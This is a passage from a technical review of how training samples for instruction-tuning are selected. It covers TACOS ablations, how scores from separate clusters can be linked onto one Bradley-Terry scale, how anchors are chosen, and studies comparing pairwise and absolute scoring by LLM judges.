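Zhao and colleagues had tested their simpler method more rigorously. They repeated the head-to-head tests with PaLM-2, a Google model, as evaluator, collected human preferences, and tested their models on benchmarks with fixed answers. He and colleagues report none of these for TACOS. The fixed-answer benchmarks would have been particularly useful because AlpaGasus had helped least on them.

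### What happened when parts of TACOS were removed

He et al. also made four altered versions of TACOS, used each to select 1,000 Alpaca samples, and trained a separate LLaMA2-7B model on each set. GPT-4 then compared each of these models with the one trained on samples selected by the full version of TACOS.

The paper's "win rates" are actually winning scores. Dividing a winning score by two gives the share of comparisons that full TACOS won, with each tie counted as half a win, so a score of 1.388 corresponds to 69.4%. The full method is always the one being scored, so a higher score means that the change being tested hurt performance more. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the same measure on the same five test sets, with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator.

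| Change to TACOS | Full TACOS wins | Ties | Full TACOS loses | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag clusters; comparisons across the whole pool | 1,310 | 170 | 580 | 1.354 |
| Clusters based on instructions instead of tags | 1,175 | 482 | 403 | 1.375 |
| Samples scored one at a time | 1,345 | 169 | 546 | 1.388 |
| Scores from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 100 | 1,586 | 275 | 199 | 1.673 |

Each row adds up to 2,060 judgments, twice the number of test instructions, so GPT-4 seems to have judged every pair of answers in both orders. By a rough calculation, the choice of test instructions makes each score uncertain by about 0.03. This is far too small to explain a score of 1.388, but large enough that the first three changes can't be ranked by importance.

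#### Scoring samples one at a time

The third row is the closest to a direct test of whether comparison helps. According to the code repository, this version kept the clusters and the 1 to 100 range but scored samples individually instead of comparatively. Full TACOS won 65% of the comparisons against it and lost 27%, a bigger margin than it had over the longest responses.

This result supports comparing samples, but some of the difference may come from scoring each sample more than once. Full TACOS scores every sample at least twice because it swaps the order. He and colleagues don't say whether the single-sample version also averaged two scores per sample. If it didn't, its scores were noisier and had more ties. They also don't say whether both versions used the same criteria.

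He and colleagues also seem to have trained each version only once. Training full TACOS a second time and comparing it with the first model could show how much training runs vary. If the second run scored close to 1 against the first, the 1.388 would be much more convincing.

#### Comparing without clusters

In the first row, the rater compared samples from anywhere in the pool, so it could compare a poem with a maths problem. The resulting model clearly lost to full TACOS. This fits the argument that comparison works best between samples of the same kind.

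The result also fits other explanations. Clustering may make the selected samples more varied, which can help regardless of the scoring method. If the longest-instruction step discards samples, removing the clusters would also have removed that filtering. If He and colleagues left the prompt unchanged, GPT-4 would have read that the two topics were related when they often weren't.

Testing a version with neither clusters nor comparisons would have helped to separate their effects. If comparison works by cancelling a shared offset, it should help more with clusters than without them. AlpaGasus is the closest substitute because it used neither, but it also had a different rater, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a narrower scale. TACOS's score of 1.56 against AlpaGasus therefore reflects at least four differences.

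#### A coarser scale did the most damage

Returning to a coarser scale of 1 to 10 hurt performance more than removing comparison did. The 1-to-10 version kept the clusters, pairs and swapped orders, but full TACOS still beat it by 1.673, a larger margin than it had over AlpaGasus or over training on all of Alpaca.

He and colleagues say this is because the finer scale can separate samples of similar quality. Ties probably play a part. If a tenth of Alpaca's samples got the top grade, about 5,200 would be tied for 1,000 places.

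However, ties alone don't fully explain such a poor result. A random choice among the top-rated samples should still make a fairly good training set, and AlpaGasus has to break ties too. The sorting program may have left tied samples in their original order. If that order followed the clusters, the first few clusters could have filled most of the places, making the selection less varied. Checking the list of selected samples would test this guess.

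The result also makes it harder to tell why TACOS beats AlpaGasus. Much of the advantage may come from the wider scale, and a developer can ask for scores from 1 to 100 without comparing samples. The experiments don't include samples scored one at a time from 1 to 10, so they can't show whether comparison helps more or less when the scale is coarse.

### No replication yet

No one appears to have published a replication of TACOS. All three of its base models date from 2023, and papers on later selection methods that use newer models don't include TACOS in their comparisons.

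Niu and colleagues developed a method, TAGS, that is close to the first half of TACOS. It writes detailed tags for each sample and arranges them in a tree, so that "matrix decomposition" sits under "linear algebra". TAGS then favours good samples that cover parts of the tree underrepresented in the selection, measuring quality with DEITA's trained scorers, which rate one sample at a time. Training on the 5% of the data that TAGS selected outperformed training on the full dataset by 5.84%. Careful tagging can therefore work well without pairwise scoring of the pool, although Niu and colleagues didn't test whether pairwise scoring would improve the results further.

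The tests of DataMaster offer some indirect evidence about pairwise ranking on newer models. Zhou and colleagues included DEFT, a 2026 method that they describe as using a language model to rank samples in pairs. DEFT beat random selection in all 18 combinations of model and pool, and beat SuperFiltering, which selects samples by how informative they are, in 12. But DEFT scores complexity and knowledge as well as quality, and has a separate rule to keep the selection diverse, so the pairwise ranking may not explain these results.

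## Can scores from different clusters be put on one scale?

In TACOS, He and colleagues score samples within clusters but then sort the whole pool into one list. This assumes that a 90 for a poem means the same as a 90 for a maths sample, although the rater may never have seen the two kinds side by side.

### One unknown constant per cluster

A new pool might contain two maths samples of quality 8 and 7 and two poems of quality 5 and 4. The rater compares the two maths samples with each other many times, then the two poems. The developer then fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one sample beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In this example, one point of quality equals one unit of score.

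The model correctly finds that the maths samples are 1 apart and that the poems are 1 apart. But adding any constant c to both poems changes nothing:

(score of Poem A + c) − (score of Poem B + c) = score of Poem A − score of Poem B

Adding a constant to every score in a cluster doesn't change the probability of any comparison within that cluster. The results are therefore equally probable whether the poems sit far above the maths samples or far below them. Each of the K clusters has its own constant. The developer can set one to zero, but the other K − 1 remain unknown, however many comparisons the rater makes within clusters. We can't tell from such data whether the best poem beats the second-best maths sample.

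Reward models have the same problem. They usually learn from preferences between two responses to one prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves every preference probability unchanged. This does little harm when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best response to one prompt, but it matters much more for ranking samples with different prompts.

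A developer could easily miss the problem because software may still return a full list of scores. If the software makes the scores in each cluster sum to zero, for example, the better maths sample and the better poem both get 0.5. The developer has then assumed, probably unintentionally, that the average poem is as good as the average maths sample.

### Connecting the clusters

Ford's condition for a unique set of Bradley-Terry scores is that, however the samples are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Hunter also describes the condition using a graph, where each sample is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. The condition holds if one can follow the arrows from every sample to every other.

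Comparisons within clusters don't determine how the scores in one cluster relate to those in another. To put a cluster of poems and a cluster of maths samples on one scale, we need to add a constant to one cluster's scores. A few comparisons between the two clusters can be enough to estimate it, but each cluster has to win at least one, because if the maths samples win every time, the constant has no finite value.

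In the example, suppose the rater also compares the weaker maths sample with the better poem 50 times, and the maths sample wins 44 times. The odds are 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is 2.0, so the maths sample's score should be 2.0 higher than the poem's.

| Sample | True quality | Score within its cluster | Score after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 8 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Maths B | 7 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
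| Poem A | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poem B | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All the gaps are now correct. In a real pool, the 50 comparisons should involve many different samples, because a rater with little noise might give the same result every time it compares one pair.

Fifty comparisons still leave the link uncertain by about 0.4 units, and that error shifts every score in the cluster by the same amount. If the developer links clusters in a chain, the errors add up, typically reaching about 4 units after 100 links, twice the gap between Maths B and Poem A. Comparing every cluster with the same anchors is safer, because any two clusters are then only two links apart, with an error of about 0.6 units. For 160 clusters this takes 8,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 260,000 needed to compare each of 52,000 samples ten times.

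#### Evidence from images and videos

The image-quality dataset TID2013 had this problem. It contains 3,000 distorted images made from 25 photographs. More than 900 people compared the images, but each person saw distorted versions of only one photograph. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2018), in *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset*, note that this left 25 disconnected groups and no common scale. They added 15,000 comparisons, many of them between photographs, to the original 400,000 or so.

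On pairs of images where the old and new scores disagreed most, the correlation with people's choices was 0.52 for the old scores and 0.69 for the new ones. Some of that improvement may come from the statistical model, because the old scores were simple counts of wins.

In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) ran a better-controlled test with 60 compressed videos made from five originals. They started with comparisons between versions of the same original, then tried two ways of adding data. With 1,350 more comparisons of the same type, the fitted scores correlated at 0.925 with ratings from a separate experiment. With 1,200 comparisons between different originals instead, the correlation was 0.979. Comparisons between different originals therefore helped more than a similar number of extra comparisons between versions of the same original.

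In a follow-up, *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling*, Zerman, Valenzise and Smolic (2019) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of comparisons. In this dataset, accuracy peaked when about 15% of the comparisons were between different originals. The peak was at about 21% in another dataset with only two originals. Comparisons within an original still mattered more.

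These percentages may not carry over to training data. The video studies had an uncompressed original for each group and assumed that all the originals were equally good, so the groups already shared a zero point. Viewers also judged only the damage done by compression, which is much narrower than the quality of a training sample.

### How exam boards link different papers

Exam boards have to compare students who sat different versions of a test. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives an example with two 100-question versions that share 20 questions.

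| | Group A, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the whole test | 72% | 77% |
| Average on the common questions | 65% | 75% |

Group B scored 5 points higher overall, but this could mean that its students were better or that its version was easier. Group B scored 10 points higher on the common questions, so it should have been about 10 points ahead on the whole test too. It was only 5 ahead, so version 2 was probably about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this considerably simplifies what exam boards do.

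In a training pool, samples correspond to students and their opponents to questions. A sample in a strong cluster is compared with strong opponents, like a student who gets the hard version of a test. Anchors that are compared with samples from every cluster correspond to the common questions.

Kolen also notes that if an exam board skips the common questions and adjusts each sitting to an average of 50, students can score higher by choosing a sitting with weaker candidates. Similarly, if the developer gave every cluster the same average score, a mediocre poem would score higher in a cluster where most of the other poems were bad.

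The common questions have to represent the whole test. In another of Kolen's examples, two groups are equally good overall, but Group A gets 70% on one type of question and 80% on the other, while Group B does the reverse. If three-quarters of the common questions are of the first type, Group A averages 72.5% on them and Group B 77.5%, so Group B wrongly looks stronger. Anchors drawn mostly from one kind of sample could distort a training pool in much the same way. As a check, Kolen suggests linking through two sets of common questions, and a developer could do the same with two sets of anchors.

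### A quota for each cluster or one ranking?

Developers can avoid putting clusters on one scale by setting a quota and taking the best few samples from each cluster, which requires only the order within clusters. This also guarantees that the model trains on samples from every cluster.

In the four-sample pool, with a data budget of two and a quota of one per cluster, the developer selects the maths sample of quality 8 and the poem of quality 5. This leaves out the maths sample of quality 7, which is better than either poem. With a single correct ranking, the developer would select both maths samples, for a total quality of 15 instead of 13.

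Quotas also depend on where the clustering algorithm draws its boundaries. If it splits the poems into sonnets and limericks, equal quotas per cluster give poetry twice as many places. Quotas proportional to cluster size avoid this, but large clusters may still be full of poor samples.

However, a single ranking is only as reliable as the comparisons that link the clusters, and the rater's offsets don't cancel in those comparisons. If the offsets favour poems over maths by 5 points, a linked ranking will select both poems, for a total of 9. The quota still gives 13, because it never compares a poem with a maths sample.

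The best way to put scores from different clusters on one scale depends on whether the clusters differ more in real quality or in how harshly the rater scores them. This is hard to know in advance, because differences in harshness between kinds of training sample are largely unmeasured. One option would be to have the language model compare samples within each cluster and have people make the much smaller number of comparisons between clusters.

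#### Clustering and Ranking

A developer can also mix the two approaches. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Ranking*, did this with a method called CaR:

1. Score every sample on its own with a small model of 550 million parameters.
2. Use k-means to sort the samples into clusters with similar content. Alpaca's samples form 161 clusters.
3. Take the 1,000 samples with the highest scores overall.
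4. Add the top-scoring sample from each cluster and remove duplicates.

The scorer was trained on Alpaca samples that language experts had revised. On held-out examples, it agreed with the experts 84.25% of the time about whether the original or the revision was better. GPT-4 agreed 63.19% of the time and GPT-3.5 57.48%, though neither had been trained on the experts' revisions. On a second set of examples, the scorer's agreement fell to 78.12%.

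These figures come from comparing two versions of the same sample, so they provide little evidence about whether the scorer scores a good poem correctly relative to a good proof, which step 3 requires.

Ge and colleagues' final set has 1,017 samples, so step 4 added only 17. The best samples from the other 144 clusters were already in the top 1,000. Although CaR combines an overall ranking with selection from each cluster, on Alpaca its selection was very nearly the same as the overall ranking's.

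Ge and colleagues also varied how many samples they took from each cluster. Adding up to five per cluster gave better results than the top 1,000 alone, and one per cluster was already close to the best, but larger numbers eventually made the model worse. Seventeen extra samples seem unlikely to make much difference to a set of 1,000, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

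A second test used only 160 samples, spread over different numbers of clusters. The table shows winning scores against reference answers, where 1 means parity.

| Selection | Vicuna (80 instructions) | Self-Instruct (252 instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from each of 40 clusters | 0.625 | 1.226 |
| 2 from each of 80 clusters | 0.600 | 1.290 |
| 1 from each of 160 clusters | 0.688 | 1.365 |

Covering more clusters helped on Self-Instruct. The pattern is less regular on Vicuna, where the best and worst results differ by a net of about seven wins. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't vary diversity while holding quality constant.

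CaR as a whole worked well on Alpaca. LLaMA 7B had a winning score of 1.448 on Self-Instruct after training on CaR's selection, compared with 1.139 for all of Alpaca and 1.123 for the AlpaGasus selection. But on a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, CaR's selection did worse than the full set. Ge and colleagues think their scorer couldn't distinguish between the samples when nearly all were good.

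### The reference sample moves the score

When two samples are given numerical grades side by side, as in TACOS, a sample may score lower beside a strong partner than beside a weak one. These grades aren't corrected for the partner's quality, as Bradley-Terry scores are.

This is a particular problem when the rater only pairs samples within clusters. Suppose it exaggerates the difference between a sample and its partner by half:

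score = quality + 0.5 × (quality − partner's quality)

Suppose the average quality is 80 in the maths cluster and 60 in the poetry cluster, and each sample is paired with one of average quality from its own cluster.

| Sample | Quality | Score beside an average partner | Score beside an anchor of quality 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths sample | 78 | 77 | 82 |
| Poem | 72 | 78 | 73 |

The poem gets the higher score because it is scored alongside weaker samples. Scoring each sample with several partners from its cluster wouldn't help, since the poem's partners would still be weaker on average. This contrast makes selecting from a single ranking somewhat like selecting a quota from each cluster.

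Using the same anchor for every sample keeps the order of the samples consistent, because the anchor shifts every score by the same amount. This assumes the rater exaggerates differences equally for poems and maths, which nobody seems to have checked.

People's ratings shift in a similar way. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image dataset whose creators collected ratings in seven sessions, each with only one type of distortion. This simplified the task but gave each session its own quality scale.

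### Choosing an anchor

The best evidence against using an excellent sample as the anchor comes from a study of chatbots, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). In it, 22 chatbots answered the same 750 questions, and five judging models compared every pair of chatbots on every question, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

The researchers used these comparisons to rank the chatbots as accurately as they could. They then let each chatbot serve as the anchor in turn, made a new ranking from only the comparisons that involved it, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judging model, the results for three anchors were:

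| Anchor | Position among the 22 chatbots | Agreement with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 0.957 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near the bottom | 0.827 |

The strongest chatbot was the worst anchor of the 22. It was also the worst when the researchers used human preferences as the standard, with an agreement of 0.324 compared with an average of 0.480. The gap between the best and worst anchors by this standard was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judging model, which was at least as large as the gap between the best and worst judging models.

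The explanation is simple. On about 500 of the 750 questions, o3 beat every other chatbot, and if two chatbots both lose to the anchor, we learn nothing about which of them is better. Suppose a share p of the chatbots beat the anchor on a question and there are no ties. Two chatbots picked at random then get different results with probability

2p(1 − p)

Two chatbots will get different verdicts against the same anchor 50% of the time if half of the chatbots beat it, but only 18% of the time if a tenth do. The judging models could also declare a tie or label a win as slight or clear, which made more comparisons useful. Even so, two chatbots got different verdicts only 45% of the time with o3 as the anchor, and 61% of the time with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

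#### What this means for training samples

The anchors in this study were chatbots, so any lesson for training samples is an inference. A superb anchor should be just as uninformative for samples, since nearly all of them will lose to it. A middling anchor alone wouldn't identify the top 1,000 of 52,000 samples either, because about 26,000 would beat it and the rater couldn't separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that "mediocre" is relative to the models under comparison, and that stronger models need a stronger anchor. For selecting data, the best anchor is probably one near the cutoff. A developer could find it in rounds, first using a middling anchor to remove the weaker half of the pool and then a stronger one for what remains.

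One comparison also gives far less information about a sample than 750 comparisons give about a chatbot. If the rater returns only a win, a draw or a loss, a single anchor sorts the whole pool into three groups, with many samples tied in each. The developer would need several anchors of different quality, or a finer score.

Ranking by anchor also relies on the assumption that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A is better than B. Judging models sometimes break this rule. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect such errors to average out over hundreds of questions, but a training sample has only one instruction and one response.

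### Does one scale for poems and proofs mean anything?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that every combination of a prompt and a response has one true value, so responses to different prompts can be compared. On that assumption, comparing across prompts is often better than comparing within one prompt, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value and large differences are easier to judge. In one of their examples, an annotator picks the better of two responses 67.5% of the time, and doubling the spread of values raises this to 77.8%.

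However, their argument also assumes that the annotator's accuracy depends only on how far apart the two values are. A rater that is harsher on maths than on poems breaks this assumption, because it can still rank the two wrongly when its bias is larger than the gap in value.

Another argument for a single scale is that, in practice, a developer who can include only a limited number of samples has to decide how many poems to give up for one more proof. Developers who set quotas also make this trade-off, but less openly. If "quality" means how much a sample improves the trained model, poems and proofs can in principle share a scale. A sample's value would then depend on what else is in the set, since the hundredth sonnet probably adds less than the first.

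The argument against a single scale is that poems and proofs are good in different ways. Kolen similarly argues that equating can correct for differences in difficulty between versions of an exam, but not for differences in content. A Bradley-Terry model will give every sample a score as long as the comparisons connect them all, even if the rater had no coherent standard for comparing a poem with a proof.

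Even images can be hard to place on a single scale. After Mikhailiuk and colleagues added all their new comparisons, their scores correlated at 0.84 with people's choices on the test pairs, even though the scores now drew on those same choices. They attributed the shortfall to fitting all the relationships in the data into one dimension.

A developer can test how well one scale fits by leaving some comparisons between clusters out of the fit and checking how well the fitted scores predict them. If the scores predict verdicts between a poem and a proof about as well as verdicts between two proofs, the rater is at least applying a consistent standard. It could still consistently underrate proofs, and to find that out, the developer would have to train models on different mixtures of poems and proofs.

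## When do language models judge better by comparing, and when worse?

Researchers test whether comparison helps by having a language model judge the same texts separately and side by side, then checking both sets of judgments against a reference such as human preferences. QuRating's ten-document test favoured comparison, but larger tests have had mixed results. Most of the larger tests compare two answers to the same question, which is easier than comparing two training samples with different instructions.

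### Comparison breaks ties

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied best-of-N selection, in which a judging model picks the best of several answers to one prompt. The data covered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, and each answer had a reference score. GPT-5 gave every answer an absolute score from 0 to 100, and Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement over random choice its picks achieved:

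recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks average 7, the best answers average 9 and the judge's picks average 7.5, recovery is 25%.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every chatbot, and GPT-5 gave all of those answers low scores, which doesn't help to choose between them. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

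Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers side by side and compared the results with its absolute scores for the same pairs.

| | Absolute scores | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's absolute scores tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 saw both answers, it picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its absolute scores didn't show.

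Averaging several absolute scores also breaks ties, but it helped much less. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on a narrower task, judging whether an answer makes appropriate use of what a chatbot knows about the user. Each of its 403 pairs had one good answer and one flawed one. When the judging models scored answers from 1 to 5, the good answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two answers side by side, they chose the good one 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the 63.0% to about 81%, still below the result for comparison. However, comparison also favored the flawed answer more often, in about 11% of pairs, versus about 1% with absolute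 scores.

### A test that comparison lost

Landesberg also ran a stricter test with all four answers to each prompt. The judge either scored each answer alone, which took four calls, or compared all six possible pairs. A third version compared four of the six pairs, to bring the compute closer to that of absolute scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, absolute scores | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
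|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Absolute scoring did better than comparison with both judges, and the six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the model and the task.

These samples are very small, though, and the results are odd. GPT-5's absolute scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts. Both judges also did better with four comparisons than with six, probably by chance. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts with four answers each, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The small test is only weak evidence that comparison generally hurts, but it is a good reason to check that comparison helps before using it.

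The choice of judge may matter more than whether it scores or compares answers. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's absolute scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B's recovered 18.6%. GPT-5.2 did better with absolute scores than GPT-5 did by comparing, even though choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the data, so GPT-5.2 may have led partly because it judges similarly to the people or model that produced them.

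### Superficial appeal

Side-by-side judging can also draw attention to the wrong differences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on two datasets with human preferences. One had 1,131 judgments of ordinary answers to MT-Bench questions. The other, LLMBar-Adversarial, had 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks impressive but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often each model agreed with people.

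| Judging model | Ordinary, absolute | Ordinary, pairwise | Misleading, absolute | Misleading, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing answers improved all four models' judgments of ordinary answers but worsened their judgments of misleading ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, so some feature of the bad answers must have led it to choose them. The drop was much smaller with GPT-4o, at about 2 points, and current models are several generations newer.

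Ties explain part of comparison's advantage on ordinary answers, because the absolute scores there were whole numbers. But comparison was also more accurate on 358 other pairs for which Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie. GPT-4o, for instance, got 93.9% right by comparing and 90.2% with absolute scores.

In one misleading pair, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other listed uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields. People preferred the vacuum cleaner because the instruction asked for a single example. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list and praised its breadth.

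The judging model often described an answer's flaw correctly and then chose that answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 explanations they read that had led to wrong verdicts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict therefore didn't help, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68.0% to 63.0%.

PrePair has the model analyze each answer in a separate call, then gives it both analyses when it compares the answers. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading pairs to 78.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36.1% to 54.2%, but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 on ordinary pairs by about 3 points. A developer rating a training pool could write one analysis per sample and reuse it in every comparison, so the extra computation would be modest. Unlike PrePair, the TACOS rater gives its scores before explaining them.

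#### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of style more directly. The study first recorded which answer in each pair of MT-Bench answers was preferred by each of four open-weight judging models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, even wrong ones. A verdict had flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

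| Change to the losing answer | Flips, absolute scores | Flips, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| More wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The large judges were about as easy to sway as the small ones. The difference between formats is large, but the measure favours absolute scores. A rewrite that moves a losing answer to a tie doesn't count as a flip, so a judge whose scores barely respond to anything would look robust. Some rewritten answers may also have been better, which the experiment can't show because it measures only changes in the verdict, not whether the verdict is correct.

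A second experiment avoids the last problem. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs", and generated answers that followed all the rules. They then changed only the style of the answers and told the judges to judge by the rules alone, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The judges gave equal absolute scores in 85–93% of cases, but when comparing answers side by side they declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

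Judges also had to choose between an answer that followed every rule and one that broke some of them. Pairwise comparison and absolute scoring both worked well until the researchers made the worse answer more assertive. Pairwise accuracy then dropped sharply when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed.

These results fit Landesberg's. A judge that nearly always picks a winner will detect real differences that absolute scores miss, but when there is no real difference, it will choose based on style. When rating training data, such a judge could favour wordy samples, which might be one reason the TACOS model wrote such long answers.

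Other items in the prompt can also influence a model's verdict. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one, the order of the other two reversed in 7–17% of cases. This adds to the doubts about DataMaster's batches of ten.

### Position bias

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured position bias by having three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Position bias can be worse with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, GPT-4o mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

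Stronger models tend to have less of this position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judging models and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But a model with an even split can still give many inconsistent verdicts if some favour the first position and others the second.

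The direction of the bias can also vary for the same model. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs of summaries on which order affected GPT-4o mini's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 of them, and whichever came first for 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on their own data.

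The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, but this can bring back many of the ties that comparison was supposed to remove. If a rater changes its verdict on 44% of pairs, at least 44% of pairs end up tied.

Absolute scoring may also be sensitive to order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a prompt has to list the possible grades in some order and proposes averaging over different orders.

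### Verdicts that go round in circles

If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can agree with all three verdicts.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular verdicts on answers from three chatbots at a time, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21–23%, regardless of the gap in ability. Random verdicts would be circular 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much better than guessing on this measure.

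Xu and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes some of the contradictions caused by position bias. They also recommend comparing every chatbot with every other one and fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. A training pool is too large to compare every pair, but comparing each sample with several different partners should help for the same reason.

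Allowing ties removes most circles but creates another kind of contradiction, in which A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that ties caused most of the contradictions in its tests. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, using the model's probabilities to break ties reduced the contradiction rate from 15.2% to 4.4%.

Such ties needn't be mistakes. Suppose three samples deserve 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the rater can't detect differences smaller than 0.5. It will call the first and second a tie, and the second and third a tie, but correctly prefer the third to the first.

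#### Do inconsistent verdicts spoil the ranking?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that critics overstate the importance of these inconsistencies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two scores. Most reversals happen between items with nearly equal scores, so they have almost no effect on the log-likelihood.

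In one study, six models judged pairs of texts from 200 school texts and 200 student essays, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the closest quarter of text pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. When verdicts that changed with the order were counted as ties, no model ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of text pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across both datasets, overall consistency predicted ranking accuracy only weakly, but consistency on distant pairs predicted it well (a correlation of 0.90).

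This argument applies quite well to top-m selection. If the rater confuses the 1,000th-best sample with the 1,001st, the training set is hardly any worse. Errors between samples that are far apart in quality harm it more, and swapping the order in which the two are shown won't reveal these errors if the rater is consistently too harsh on one kind of sample.

### Items with different instructions

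The closest equivalent to comparing training samples is comparing other items that don't share a prompt. Exam questions are useful here because their difficulty is known from real candidates' results. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged 658 reading-comprehension questions. The rank correlation with true difficulty was 0.404 when it compared questions and 0.183 when it rated them one at a time.

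Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with six open-weight models and questions from two American medical licensing exams, the USMLE and the PANCE. The models compared each question with others at least 40 times, in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the results into scores. Comparison gave higher correlations in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, it raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.424 on the USMLE and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the PANCE. The exception was Gemma 3 27B on the PANCE, where comparison lowered the correlation from 0.154 to 0.062.

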